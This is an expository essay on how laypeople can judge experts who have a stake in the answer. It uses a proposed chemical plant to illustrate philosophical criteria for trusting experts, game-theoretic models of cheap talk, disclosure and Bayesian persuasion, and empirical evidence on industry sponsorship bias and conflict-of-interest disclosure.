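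### What a layperson can check

Goldman wanted to show that a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree can have good reasons for trusting one over the other. He lists five sources of evidence the layperson might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, assessments by people who can judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. When one party holds all the data, some of these sources are unavailable.

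Experts' arguments help a layperson mostly when the layperson can compare them. Goldman admits that a layperson usually cannot judge an expert's premises, but thinks they can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other does not. He calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a sign of greater expertise. The company has no informed opponent, so its arguments will always go unanswered. Guerrero warns that even in a real debate, a good coach can train a speaker to give confident answers that have no substance.

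Agreement fails for a reason that Goldman sets out mathematically. If an expert, X, believes a hypothesis *H*, the weight of that fact as evidence depends on a likelihood ratio:

> P(X believes *H*, if *H* is true) ÷ P(X believes *H*, if *H* is false)

The higher the ratio, the more X's belief should raise the hearer's confidence. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the hearer multiplies this by another ratio:

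> P(Y believes *H*, if X does and *H* is true) ÷ P(Y believes *H*, if X does and *H* is false)

If Y is equally likely to follow X whether or not *H* is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and his extreme example is a guru's devoted follower. The company might bring a manager, a safety officer and a hired consultant to the town meeting. If the manager and the consultant just repeat the safety officer's summary of the valve records, the residents have heard one opinion three times. The consultant's agreement would count for more if she had checked the records independently and would have objected to an error.

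The residents can still check an expert's credentials, but these mainly help answer the first of Guerrero's questions. An engineering degree is evidence that someone can read a failure report, but little evidence that they will describe it candidly. The residents can also still get evidence about the expert's interests, which is the easiest kind to obtain. But Goldman uses such evidence to favour an unbiased expert over a biased one, and the residents have no unbiased expert. Guerrero remarks that a customer gains little from learning that a salesman wants to make a sale.

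An expert's track record is the most promising evidence. Goldman's example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Ordinary people cannot check the calculation now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right must know something that others do not. Residents could find out whether the company told other towns that the danger was slight, and whether tanks later burst there. They would learn little about slow leaks, which might never be traced to a plant. Ten years without an accident is also weak evidence of safety if even a badly run plant would have one only once in a century.

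Guerrero adds a second kind of track record, for what he calls epistemic integrity. Warning signs include past misleading statements, claims of expertise outside one's field, and a refusal to disclose data or detailed results. The company shows the last of these by keeping its records private. It may have an innocent reason, such as protecting a trade secret, but a resident can notice the refusal without understanding engineering.

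Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that criteria like Goldman's cannot do what Goldman wanted. Laypeople do use them, but using them well in a serious dispute takes expertise they lack. For example, to judge whether experts agree too readily, a layperson has to know how much people in that field should rely on one another. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy compares laypeople who try to settle such matters to experts who pass judgment outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. In his view, the criteria only *extend* trust that people already have, without giving them an independent reason to trust anyone. Someone who trusts a university will trust its graduates, and someone who trusts a dubious institute will trust its prizewinners.

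The controversy over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine supports part of this argument. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British gastroenterologist, and his co-authors published a study of twelve patients that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, Irzik and Kurtulmus judge that the evidence available to laypeople at first favoured trusting him, since he worked at a major teaching hospital and the study had appeared in *The Lancet*. He had not told the journal's editor that he was involved in a patent application for a new measles vaccine, or that he had been paid to look for evidence for a lawsuit against vaccine makers. An official inquiry later found him guilty of serious professional misconduct.

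But Irzik and Kurtulmus also think that parents could, with some effort, have worked out whom to trust years before the inquiry. In 2001 the Medical Research Council, a government research agency, published a review that found no evidence for the link and listed its members' credentials and possible conflicts of interest. Levy could reply that this would convince only parents who already trusted the Council. That is probably true, but those parents still had better reasons than parents who relied on Wakefield's word alone, because a second group of experts, who did not share his interests, had examined the evidence. Levy's argument seems strong against the claim that people can judge experts without any prior trust, but weaker against the more modest claim that they can avoid some bad ones.

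Levy and Guerrero both conclude that the remedy lies mostly with institutions. Guerrero sketches a public database that would record experts' successes and lapses of integrity, and from which courts or journalists could pick experts at random. He admits that it would help less where all the experts share a bias. He also describes ways to align experts' interests with laypeople's. In a story he cites, the officials responsible for protecting a Chinese airline's computers from the millennium bug had to be on a flight as the year 2000 began. Similarly, the directors of the company that runs the plant could move their families to the street beside it, which would give them a strong reason to prevent the accidents they know how to prevent. Guerrero says that such schemes avoid the problem of trusting experts rather than solve it.

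### Lying, selecting and deciding how much evidence is enough

A stake can distort what an expert says in several ways, which call for different checks. The simplest is lying. If the manager says the danger is slight when the records show it is serious, anyone who obtained the records could prove the lie, and the company would face lawsuits and disgrace. That risk gives the residents some protection, but only weak protection while the records stay secret.

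An expert can also mislead by choosing which truths to tell. The company could publish accurate failure counts for its newer plants and leave out the two older ones with the valve trouble. Checking the published numbers would not expose the omission, because they are all correct. For Irzik and Kurtulmus, a member of the public has warranted trust in a scientific claim only if the scientists believe it and have reported it truthfully, accurately and *wholly*, and only if it came from reliable research. The person must also take the scientists' word as a strong reason to believe the claim, and have good reasons to think that the research was reliable and the report honest. If people later discover that scientists withheld crucial information, Irzik and Kurtulmus say, the scientists have betrayed their trust. Avitabile and Demichelis (2024) would add that experts should help laypeople to inquire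 further, not hinder them. If the company listed all its plants, including those whose figures it had left out, residents would at least know which figures to ask for.

The third way is harder to detect because it can happen without the expert saying anything false or leaving anything out. Experts must decide how much evidence to demand before they call something safe or dangerous. Whatever they decide, they may raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss a real problem (a false negative). Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

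Suppose a plant with acceptable valves averages two failures a decade. Some decades will be worse by chance, so the engineers need a rule for when to report a problem. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, two possible rules would perform as follows.

| Engineers report a problem after | Chance of a false alarm if the valves are acceptable | Chance of missing the problem if valves fail twice as often |
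|---|---|---|
| 4 or more failures | 14% | 43% |
| 6 or more failures | 2% | 79% |

If the plant has five failures, the engineers will report a problem under the first rule and nothing unusual under the second. Neither report is a lie. The second rule also follows scientific convention, because researchers commonly accept no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a rule of five or more failures would slightly exceed that. But false alarms cost the company money, while missed problems mostly harm the residents. The company therefore has a reason to prefer the second rule, and its engineers may never think of that preference as a bias.

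Wilholt (2013), in *Epistemic Trust in Science*, argues that no purely scientific standard can settle how researchers should balance the reliability of positive results, the reliability of negative results and the rate at which an investigation gives definite answers. The right balance depends on how bad the consequences of each outcome would be, which is a value judgment. In the best case, then, trusting someone as a source of information includes relying on them to have the right attitude to the consequences of their work.

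Irzik and Kurtulmus build this into a stronger kind of trust, which they call enhanced trust. Where public welfare is at stake, it requires that the scientists weigh the two kinds of error as the member of the public would, and that the member of the public has reason to believe they do. In their example, a professor has two honest and competent teaching assistants, each of whom reports a student for cheating. One shares the professor's worry about accusing the innocent, and the other cares more about catching every cheater. The professor trusts both but will act more readily on the first assistant's report.

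Irzik and Kurtulmus still count trust without this agreement as real trust, partly because the public may weigh the errors badly, for instance by ignoring long-term harm. They do not claim that scientists should always adopt the public's view. In the plant case, though, the people who bear the danger have a strong claim to a say in how much evidence is enough. The company could pass every test of competence and honesty and still mean something different by "slight" than the residents would. Goldman's criteria are not much help here because, as Irzik and Kurtulmus point out, such criteria indicate whether research is reliable, not how scientists have balanced the two errors. Irzik and Kurtulmus suggest forums in which scientists and ordinary citizens spend days or weeks discussing an issue. Residents and engineers could use one to agree on a rule for the valves, and they should do so before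 anyone counts the failures, since afterwards the company would know which rule gave the answer it wanted.

### When the expert speaks against interest

If the manager had instead told the meeting that the danger was serious, most residents would have believed him at once. Goldman's likelihood ratio explains why, if we apply it to what experts say as well as what they believe. For example, of 100 companies whose plants are only slightly dangerous, 99 might say that the danger is slight and one that it is serious. Of 100 companies whose plants are seriously dangerous, 80 might still say that the danger is slight and 20 might admit that it is serious.

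Suppose a resident starts out thinking that the danger is equally likely to be slight or serious. If a company says it is slight, the resident's confidence that this is true should rise only from 50 to about 55 per cent, because both groups of companies usually say this. If the company says it is serious, the resident should become about 95 per cent confident that it is. The companies are equally expert either way, but the admission is stronger evidence because a company has little reason to make it unless it is true.

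The admission is weaker evidence if the speaker has something to gain from it. A pesticide maker that calls its product dangerously strong is also telling farmers that it works. If it adds that only large, licensed firms should be allowed to handle the chemical, it may be trying to keep out smaller competitors. In the example of the two hundred companies, suppose that 15 of those with slight dangers would call them serious for such reasons. A resident who hears "serious" should then be only about 57 per cent confident that the danger is serious. Residents therefore have to work out how much a statement helps or harms the speaker overall, and an interested expert may understand that better than they do.

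The timing of an admission matters too, because a company that admits to a leak the day before a newspaper reports it has given up very little. An admission can also be a way to gain trust for another claim. The manager might concede that the plant will be noisy and smell bad on warm days, and then say that the tanks are sound. The residents have reason to believe him about the noise and the smell. They may also decide that he is frank, but a company could make those concessions whether or not its tanks were sound.

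Even an admission against the speaker's own interest is mainly evidence of sincerity. An engineer who risks her job to warn the town almost certainly believes what she says, but she may have misread the data. And an admission supports only what the speaker has admitted. If the company says two valves failed last year, the residents can be fairly confident that at least two did, but they have much less reason to believe that no others failed.

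## How much an interested party's word can convey: three models

Residents who know what the company wants can work out what it would say in each situation and interpret its statements accordingly. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, shows how much they could learn this way, which depends on the rules the company faces. Economists have a standard model for each of three cases. In the first, the company can say anything. In the second, it can keep quiet but not lie. In the third, it can choose what to test but must report the result. In all three models, both sides reason perfectly, know what the other wants and care only about outcomes. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own part.

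### When the company can say anything

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. "The danger is slight" is cheap talk as long as the company keeps its valve records secret. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when the speaker's and hearer's interests partly overlap, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

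In the plant case, the danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the value. The residents choose how much precaution to demand, and they want it to equal the danger. The company wants 0.1 less because precautions cost money, though it does not want an accident either. For each side, being twice as far from its preferred level is four times as bad.

The company cannot credibly announce the exact danger. Suppose the danger is 0.5. If the residents believed every figure, the company would announce 0.4 and get exactly the precaution it wanted. If the residents foresaw this and added 0.1 to each figure, the company would announce 0.3 instead, and so on.

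Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the company says "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. Residents who hear "low" know only that the danger is between 0 and 0.7, so they expect 0.35 and choose that much precaution. If they hear "high", they choose 0.85. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the company wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so either message suits it equally. When the danger is 0.65, it wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it says "low". When the danger is 0.75, it wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it says "high". It admits to the serious danger because "low" would bring less precaution than even the company thinks wise.

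The cut-off, *c*, has to be the point where the company is indifferent:

> (*c* − 0.1) − *c*/2 = (1 + *c*)/2 − (*c* − 0.1)

The only solution is *c* = 0.7. *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky's (2024) MIT course notes on cheap talk, gives the general rule that neighbouring ranges differ in width by four times the company's bias. Here each range must be 0.4 wider than the one above it. Two ranges fit on the scale, with widths of 0.7 and 0.3, but three do not. Even if the top range had no width, the other two would need widths of 0.4 and 0.8, which total more than 1. The same rule gives the maximum number of ranges for other biases.

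| How much less precaution the company wants | Largest number of credible messages |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells the residents nothing |

Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, although the theorem was correct (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*).

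These numbers are upper limits. There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the residents ignore whatever the company says, so the company has no reason to choose its words carefully. Wolitzky reports an argument by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel for expecting more than babbling. An equilibrium fails their test if a speaker with the worst possible news would want to confess it, if it could. In the babbling equilibrium the residents always choose 0.5. A company with a danger of 1 wants 0.9, so it would rather confess and get 1, and babbling fails the test. The two-message equilibrium passes because the company gets 0.85 by saying "high", which is closer to 0.9 than the 1 it would get by confessing.

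The company also loses from the vagueness. The residents' average squared error is about 0.083 if they hear nothing, 0.031 with two messages and zero if they know the truth. The company's average loss is that error plus a fixed 0.01 for its bias, so it would gain if it could commit to telling the truth, but it cannot make that commitment with words that nobody can check.

In one respect this example makes the plant case look better than it is, because the residents are deciding whether to have the plant at all. If the company wants a yes however great the danger, it will say whatever gets a yes, so nothing it says can be evidence of safety. Wolitzky gives this as a standard case in which every equilibrium is uninformative. This result supports Guerrero's conclusion that an interested expert's word alone is not enough, without relying on any theory of knowledge.

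The company could still inform the town about questions in which it has no stake. In an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two products and does not care which one a customer buys. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Likewise, a company that wanted approval for either of two sites could tell the town which was safer. But if the land at one site were slightly cheaper, the company could easily call that site safer for that reason alone. Wolitzky therefore doubts that such equilibria are robust.

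The model also leaves out honesty. Its company lies whenever lying is profitable, whereas real managers may dislike lying or fear being found out. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying with no downside and being unable to lie as two ends of a continuum. Suppose that 30 of every 100 such plants are safe, and that the residents will agree to a plant if they think it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Some companies always tell the truth, and the rest always say "safe". If four in seven companies are honest, the owners of 40 of the 70 unsafe plants will admit the danger and the other 30 will say "safe". The owners of the 30 safe plants will also say "safe", so half of the 60 owners who say it are right, which is just enough for the residents to agree. If fewer companies were honest, the residents should refuse. So cheap talk can be worth acting on, but only if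 the residents have evidence of the company's honesty besides the statement itself.

### When the company can keep quiet but cannot lie

Now suppose the company may withhold its records, but anything it publishes must be genuine. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) similarly analyses a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. It shows that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

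Suppose the company's records show a danger of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, all equally likely, and the company wants the residents to think the danger is as small as possible. If companies kept quiet whatever their records showed, the residents would expect a silent company to have the average danger, 0.5. A company with a record of 0.1 or 0.3 would then gain by publishing it. Once the residents realise this, they expect a higher danger from companies that stay silent, which gives a company with a record of 0.5 a reason to publish too.

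| Records that companies still withhold | Average danger among them | Companies that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | none |

In the end only the company with the worst record has no reason to publish, and residents can infer its record from its silence. Milgrom's proof reaches the same conclusion in one step. A company can always publish everything, so in equilibrium it never looks worse than its record. Since the residents' estimates must also be right on average, no company can look better than its record either.

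Vague statements do not help the company. If it publishes proof that its valves "meet or exceed" a standard, the residents will infer that the valves only just meet it, because a company with better valves would have said so. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". It lets the residents learn the whole truth by relying on the company's wish to look as safe as it can, without trusting the company in Baier's or Hawley's sense.

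The result needs strong assumptions. The residents must be able to verify what the company publishes, they must know which outcome it favors, and publishing must cost it nothing. They must also be able to tell when it is withholding something, which Milgrom says amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

That last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that half of all companies, regardless of how dangerous their plants are, have never counted their valve failures and cannot prove that they have no count. A silent company may be hiding a bad record or have no record at all. Companies with records of 0.7 and 0.9 keep quiet, and the residents, reasoning correctly, expect a danger of about 0.59 from a silent company, so both companies look safer than they are. The company with the worst record gains most from this, and it also gains if people believe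 such records are rare.

The residents also need time to take in the evidence. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's facts and shows that in one equilibrium the seller presents the most favourable ones. If the company has records for twenty plants and the town meeting has time for three, it will show the best three. The residents will not be fooled, because they will assume that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those three, but they will not learn how much worse the others are.

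Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between interested parties can make up for such weaknesses. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences, one interested party may be enough. Otherwise, even competition is not generally enough. It helps more when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, because the decision-maker then needs less prior knowledge and less skill at interpreting silence.

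Suppose an environmental group that opposes the plant also had the valve records. Like Guerrero's opposed gun experts, each side would supply what the other left out, so even a resident who had never thought about what an omission might mean would see every record. A rival chemical company bidding for the same site would be less useful, because it would expose the first company's bad valves, but both companies would keep quiet about a danger common to all such plants.

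Hearers in experiments are less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders choose whether to disclose private information to receivers, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Unless they had repeated feedback, many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld information was. Carelessness in acting on their beliefs does not seem to have been the main problem, because their actions matched the beliefs they stated.

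In the plant case, suppose the residents assume that a silent company's danger is 0.6 instead of 0.9. Companies with records of 0.7 and 0.9 will then stay silent, and the average danger among them will be 0.8. The residents will underestimate the danger from every silent company, and the companies will have no reason to correct them. Repeated feedback would help, but a town is likely to vote on only one chemical plant in a generation.

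### When the company designs the test

Even a company that must publish every result can decide what to measure. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a speaker who chooses a test, shows the hearer how it works and must report the result honestly. Neither side knows the truth beforehand. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation to persuade a judge to convict, and the same numbers fit the plant.

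The company and the residents both initially put the chance that the plant is safe at 0.3. The residents will agree to the plant only if that chance is at least 0.5, so they would refuse without a test and agree 30 per cent of the time with a perfect one. The company can win agreement more often with a test that passes every safe plant and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Of 100 such plants, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones would pass. A plant that passed would therefore have a 0.5 chance of being safe, and the residents would agree 60 per cent of the time.

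| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 safe plants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 unsafe plants | 30 | 40 |

Sixty plants pass, and half of those are safe. A resident who hears that the plant has passed therefore puts its chance of being safe at exactly 0.5, and agrees. The company gets agreement 60 per cent of the time, although everyone knows that 70 per cent of the plants are unsafe and that the company designed the test to get a yes.

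The residents reason correctly. Rational people's beliefs after a test must average out to what they believed before it, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit on what a test designer can make a rational hearer believe. A failed test does the company no harm, because the residents would have refused anyway. The company therefore designs a test that passes every safe plant and as many unsafe ones as it can while the residents still accept a pass.

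The residents gain nothing from the test. Without it, they would refuse all 100 plants and be right about 70 of them. With it, they are right to refuse 40 and right to accept 30, again 70 in total. A perfect test would have made them right every time. Disclosure and understanding, two of the usual elements of informed consent, don't prevent this. The company disclosed the test's design and result, and the residents understood both perfectly, but the test still didn't improve their choice because the company decided what it would reveal. The same problem can arise wherever the party that wants agreement designs the test, including when AI developers design safety tests for their own models.

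The residents can improve the test by setting a higher standard in advance. If they agreed only when the chance of safety was at least 0.75, the company would have to cut the share of unsafe plants that passed to one-seventh. Forty plants would then pass, ten of them unsafe. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a hearer who could commit to refusing anything short of certainty would force the speaker to provide a perfect test. But the commitment is hard to keep. Once a plant has passed the weaker test, residents who would be content with a 0.5 chance have no reason to refuse it, and the company may count on that.

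Even a small independent check after a pass would also help, because a pass leaves the residents exactly on the borderline, where a little more evidence could change their decision. The company would have to allow for this when designing its test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow think their assumption of honest reporting is realistic in some settings. Medical researchers have to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want to publish it in a major journal, so they cannot quietly change the design later. Tobacco companies commission outside studies of smoking and can limit how precise these are, but may find it hard to suppress the results. Even if the company is free to withhold the test result, the outcome is the same as long as the residents know the test's design and can verify anything the company says about the result, because they will treat silence as bad news. The disclosure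 argument therefore still applies, but the company only has to reveal facts it has chosen to produce.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other rules of communication would let the company win agreement more than 60 per cent of the time from residents who reason this well. If companies in this position won agreement more often than that, at least some residents would be reasoning badly.

Much depends on the residents having only two options. In another of their examples, a politician chooses a policy on a continuous scale and a lobbyist decides what study to fund. Except in a borderline case, the lobbyist does best by funding either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely the lobby's preferred policy follows the facts. The company in the cheap-talk example, which wanted 0.1 less precaution than the residents, would choose a perfect test if it could commit to reporting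 the result. A town might therefore get better information by negotiating over how much protection it gets than by voting yes or no. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that the lobbying result fits poorly with the observation that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or the parties' interests may differ from those in the example.

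The model fits the plant case imperfectly because the company has already seen its records. If the company knew its plant was safe, it would want a strict test to prove it, so its choice of a lax test would itself be a reason for suspicion.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses cases in which the speaker can sometimes replace the official report with any message it likes, without the hearer knowing. Suppose the company could do this for one plant in five, and would then always report a pass. For the residents still to agree after a pass, the official test could pass only two-sevenths of the unsafe plants instead of three-sevenths. The company would still get their agreement 60 per cent of the time. If it could replace half the reports, even a perfect official test would not persuade the residents. The 30 safe plants would pass along with 35 unsafe ones, so a plant that passed would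 have only a 46 per cent chance of being safe. The residents can rely on a pass from a perfect test only if at least four reports in seven are genuine. When they had only the company's word, they needed the same share of companies to be honest.

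## Evidence on how stakes bend expert accounts and whether disclosing them helps

The residents in these three models know what the company wants and allow for it perfectly, but real listeners have to guess how much a stake has distorted an expert's account. Some of the best measurements of this distortion come from medicine, where drug companies often fund the trials of their own drugs.

### How much sponsorship changes the answer

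Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was published by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low. Only four papers covered harms, and their results were too imprecise to show whether sponsored studies differed from the others.

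A ratio of 1.27 is fairly modest. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The difference could also arise without bias if companies pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, since sponsored drugs would then be better on average.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids this problem by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had funded the trial. In one of her examples, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are very few, but drug quality cannot explain the general pattern, because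 the drugs were the same.

The largest effect was found in research on tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews on passive smoking. Two assessors graded their quality without knowing who had written them. Of the 39 reviews that concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year, those ties were the only factor associated with that conclusion (odds ratio 88.4).

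An odds ratio of 88.4 compares odds, the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so it does not mean that affiliated authors were 88 times as likely to call passive smoking harmless. If one in ten unaffiliated reviews reached that conclusion, the ratio would imply that about nine in ten affiliated ones did. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, but even its lower end would imply nearly two in three. Review authors run no experiments, so the affiliated authors could reach their conclusion by how they interpreted other people's data, without falsifying any.

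A recent figure from nutrition should be treated with more caution. VegOut (2026), a vegan magazine with some stake of its own, reports that in an analysis of 500 studies of eating meat, those with ties to the meat industry were roughly 16 times more likely to reach favourable conclusions about meat. If that is another odds ratio, it is not comparable with Cochrane's 1.27.

### How a rigorous study can still favour its sponsor

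Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored and unsponsored studies did about equally well at assigning patients to treatments at random, concealing the assignments in advance, following patients up and reporting the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. A reader using a standard checklist would therefore have trusted them at least as much as unsponsored studies. Sponsored studies did worse only in that their conclusions agreed less often with their results.

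Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks don't detect whatever produces the bias. Medical Xpress (2017) reports their list of ways a sponsor can influence a study, from framing the question to putting "spin" on the conclusions, and three of these ways don't require bad science.

The first is the choice of comparison. A trial can accurately show that a new drug beats a weak rival, or a strong rival at a low dose, without helping doctors decide whether to prescribe it. Similarly, the chemical company could prove that its valves fail less often than valves from the 1970s.

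A sponsor can also choose a convenient outcome to measure. For example, a company can report an excellent record by counting burst tanks and never testing the groundwater. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, rather than outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Because nearly all the trials did this, it cannot explain differences between sponsors, but it shows how much room sponsors have to choose what they measure.

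Selective publication can also favour a sponsor's drug. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and the maker of one runs 24 flawless trials, of which 12 happen to favour its drug and 12 the other. If the company publishes all 12 favourable trials and only two of the others, its drug will have won 12 of 14 published trials, the same score as Effexor's. A checklist would reveal no fault in any of those 14. Wyeth may not have done this, but Oostrom found that publication bias was important to the sponsorship effect, while features of the trials such as their length, dosage and size explained little of it.

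Sponsors can therefore combine the advantages of two of the models by designing the test and then withholding some of the results. Registering trials in advance lets outsiders notice when one goes unpublished, and Oostrom thinks it may be effective against the bias. Publishing a trial's protocol seems to do less. Among the 409 industry-funded trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of those with a full protocol available and 84 per cent of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

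### Telling the hearer about the stake

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Barnes and Bero recommended disclosure for review authors, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends stating the funder's exact role as well as its name. According to Daylian Cain's doctoral dissertation, disclosure works only if hearers can estimate how far the stake has influenced the speaker and correct for that influence, and if they also correct for any harm the disclosure itself does.

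Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the details. The 147 participants were students, and the six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Hearers read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and made a guess. The experimenters paid all hearers for accurate guesses. They paid some advisers for the hearer's accuracy too, and paid the others more the higher the hearer guessed. Some hearers with advisers in the second group also read, in large bold type just below the advice, that the adviser would earn more if they guessed higher.

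| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Hearer's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of hearer's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. The gap between the advice and the hearers' guesses grew by only about $2.50, which could have been due to chance, and the hearers' errors grew by almost a third. Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect hearers to apply. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the hearer has had fair warning.

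Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Nearly everyone underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, although the individual guesses were further off.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this by using four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers had tax valuations and the prices of comparable houses, and each hearer kept the same adviser for all four houses. Advisers who wanted high guesses suggested about $236,000 on average when their stake was hidden and $255,000 when they had to write it out by hand. This time disclosure clearly made hearers more sceptical. Those who knew of the stake took off about $14,000 more than those who did not, but the advice had gone up by $19,000. Hearers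 who knew of the stake also earned over a third less for their accuracy.

One problem is that people find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. In an experiment Cain describes, 112 students were asked questions such as the population of the United States and shown suggested answers that were 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the suggestions came from somebody who wanted their answers to be too high, or too low. Their answers still followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

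### Following advice one trusts less

Disclosure can also affect what people do without making them believe the speaker. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which an adviser recommended one of two die-rolls to a chooser, for prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. In a pre-test, 98 per cent of people preferred roll A, but most advisers got a prize only if the chooser took roll B. In the disclosure condition, these advisers had to write this on the advice form they gave the chooser.

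In the first experiment, 42 per cent of choosers took the worse roll when they did not know about the adviser's stake, compared with 76 per cent when they knew. Yet those who knew trusted the advice less, and they reported more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about turning the advice down. Sah and colleagues call this a panhandler effect, because a disclosure such as "I get nothing if you choose die A" sounds like a request for a favour. The next table gives the share who took the worse roll among choosers whose adviser had recommended it.

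| Setting | Stake not disclosed | Adviser discloses stake |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| Only the adviser knows one of the prizes | 64% | 87% |
| Choice made in private | 15% | 59% |
| Choice made in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
| The same people after reconsidering in private | 28% | 50% |

Except in the experiment with the hidden prize, these people were given every fact about both rolls. They were not misinformed about the prizes or the adviser, yet many chose what they probably would not have chosen alone. Similarly, if the plant's manager told the town meeting that his bonus depended on the vote and then asked for a show of hands, some residents might believe him less and still raise their hands. They would probably give way less readily over their health than over a gift card, though. The second experiment used larger prizes, but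 the largest was a $50 voucher, so it hardly settles that question.

These experiments do not confirm that disclosure makes advice worse. In the first, 77 per cent of advisers with a hidden stake recommended the worse roll, compared with 88 per cent of those who disclosed their stake, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the fifth, the disclosing advisers gave somewhat better advice. Perhaps a choice between two rolls leaves little room for exaggeration, whereas an adviser estimating the value of a jar of coins can always add a few dollars.

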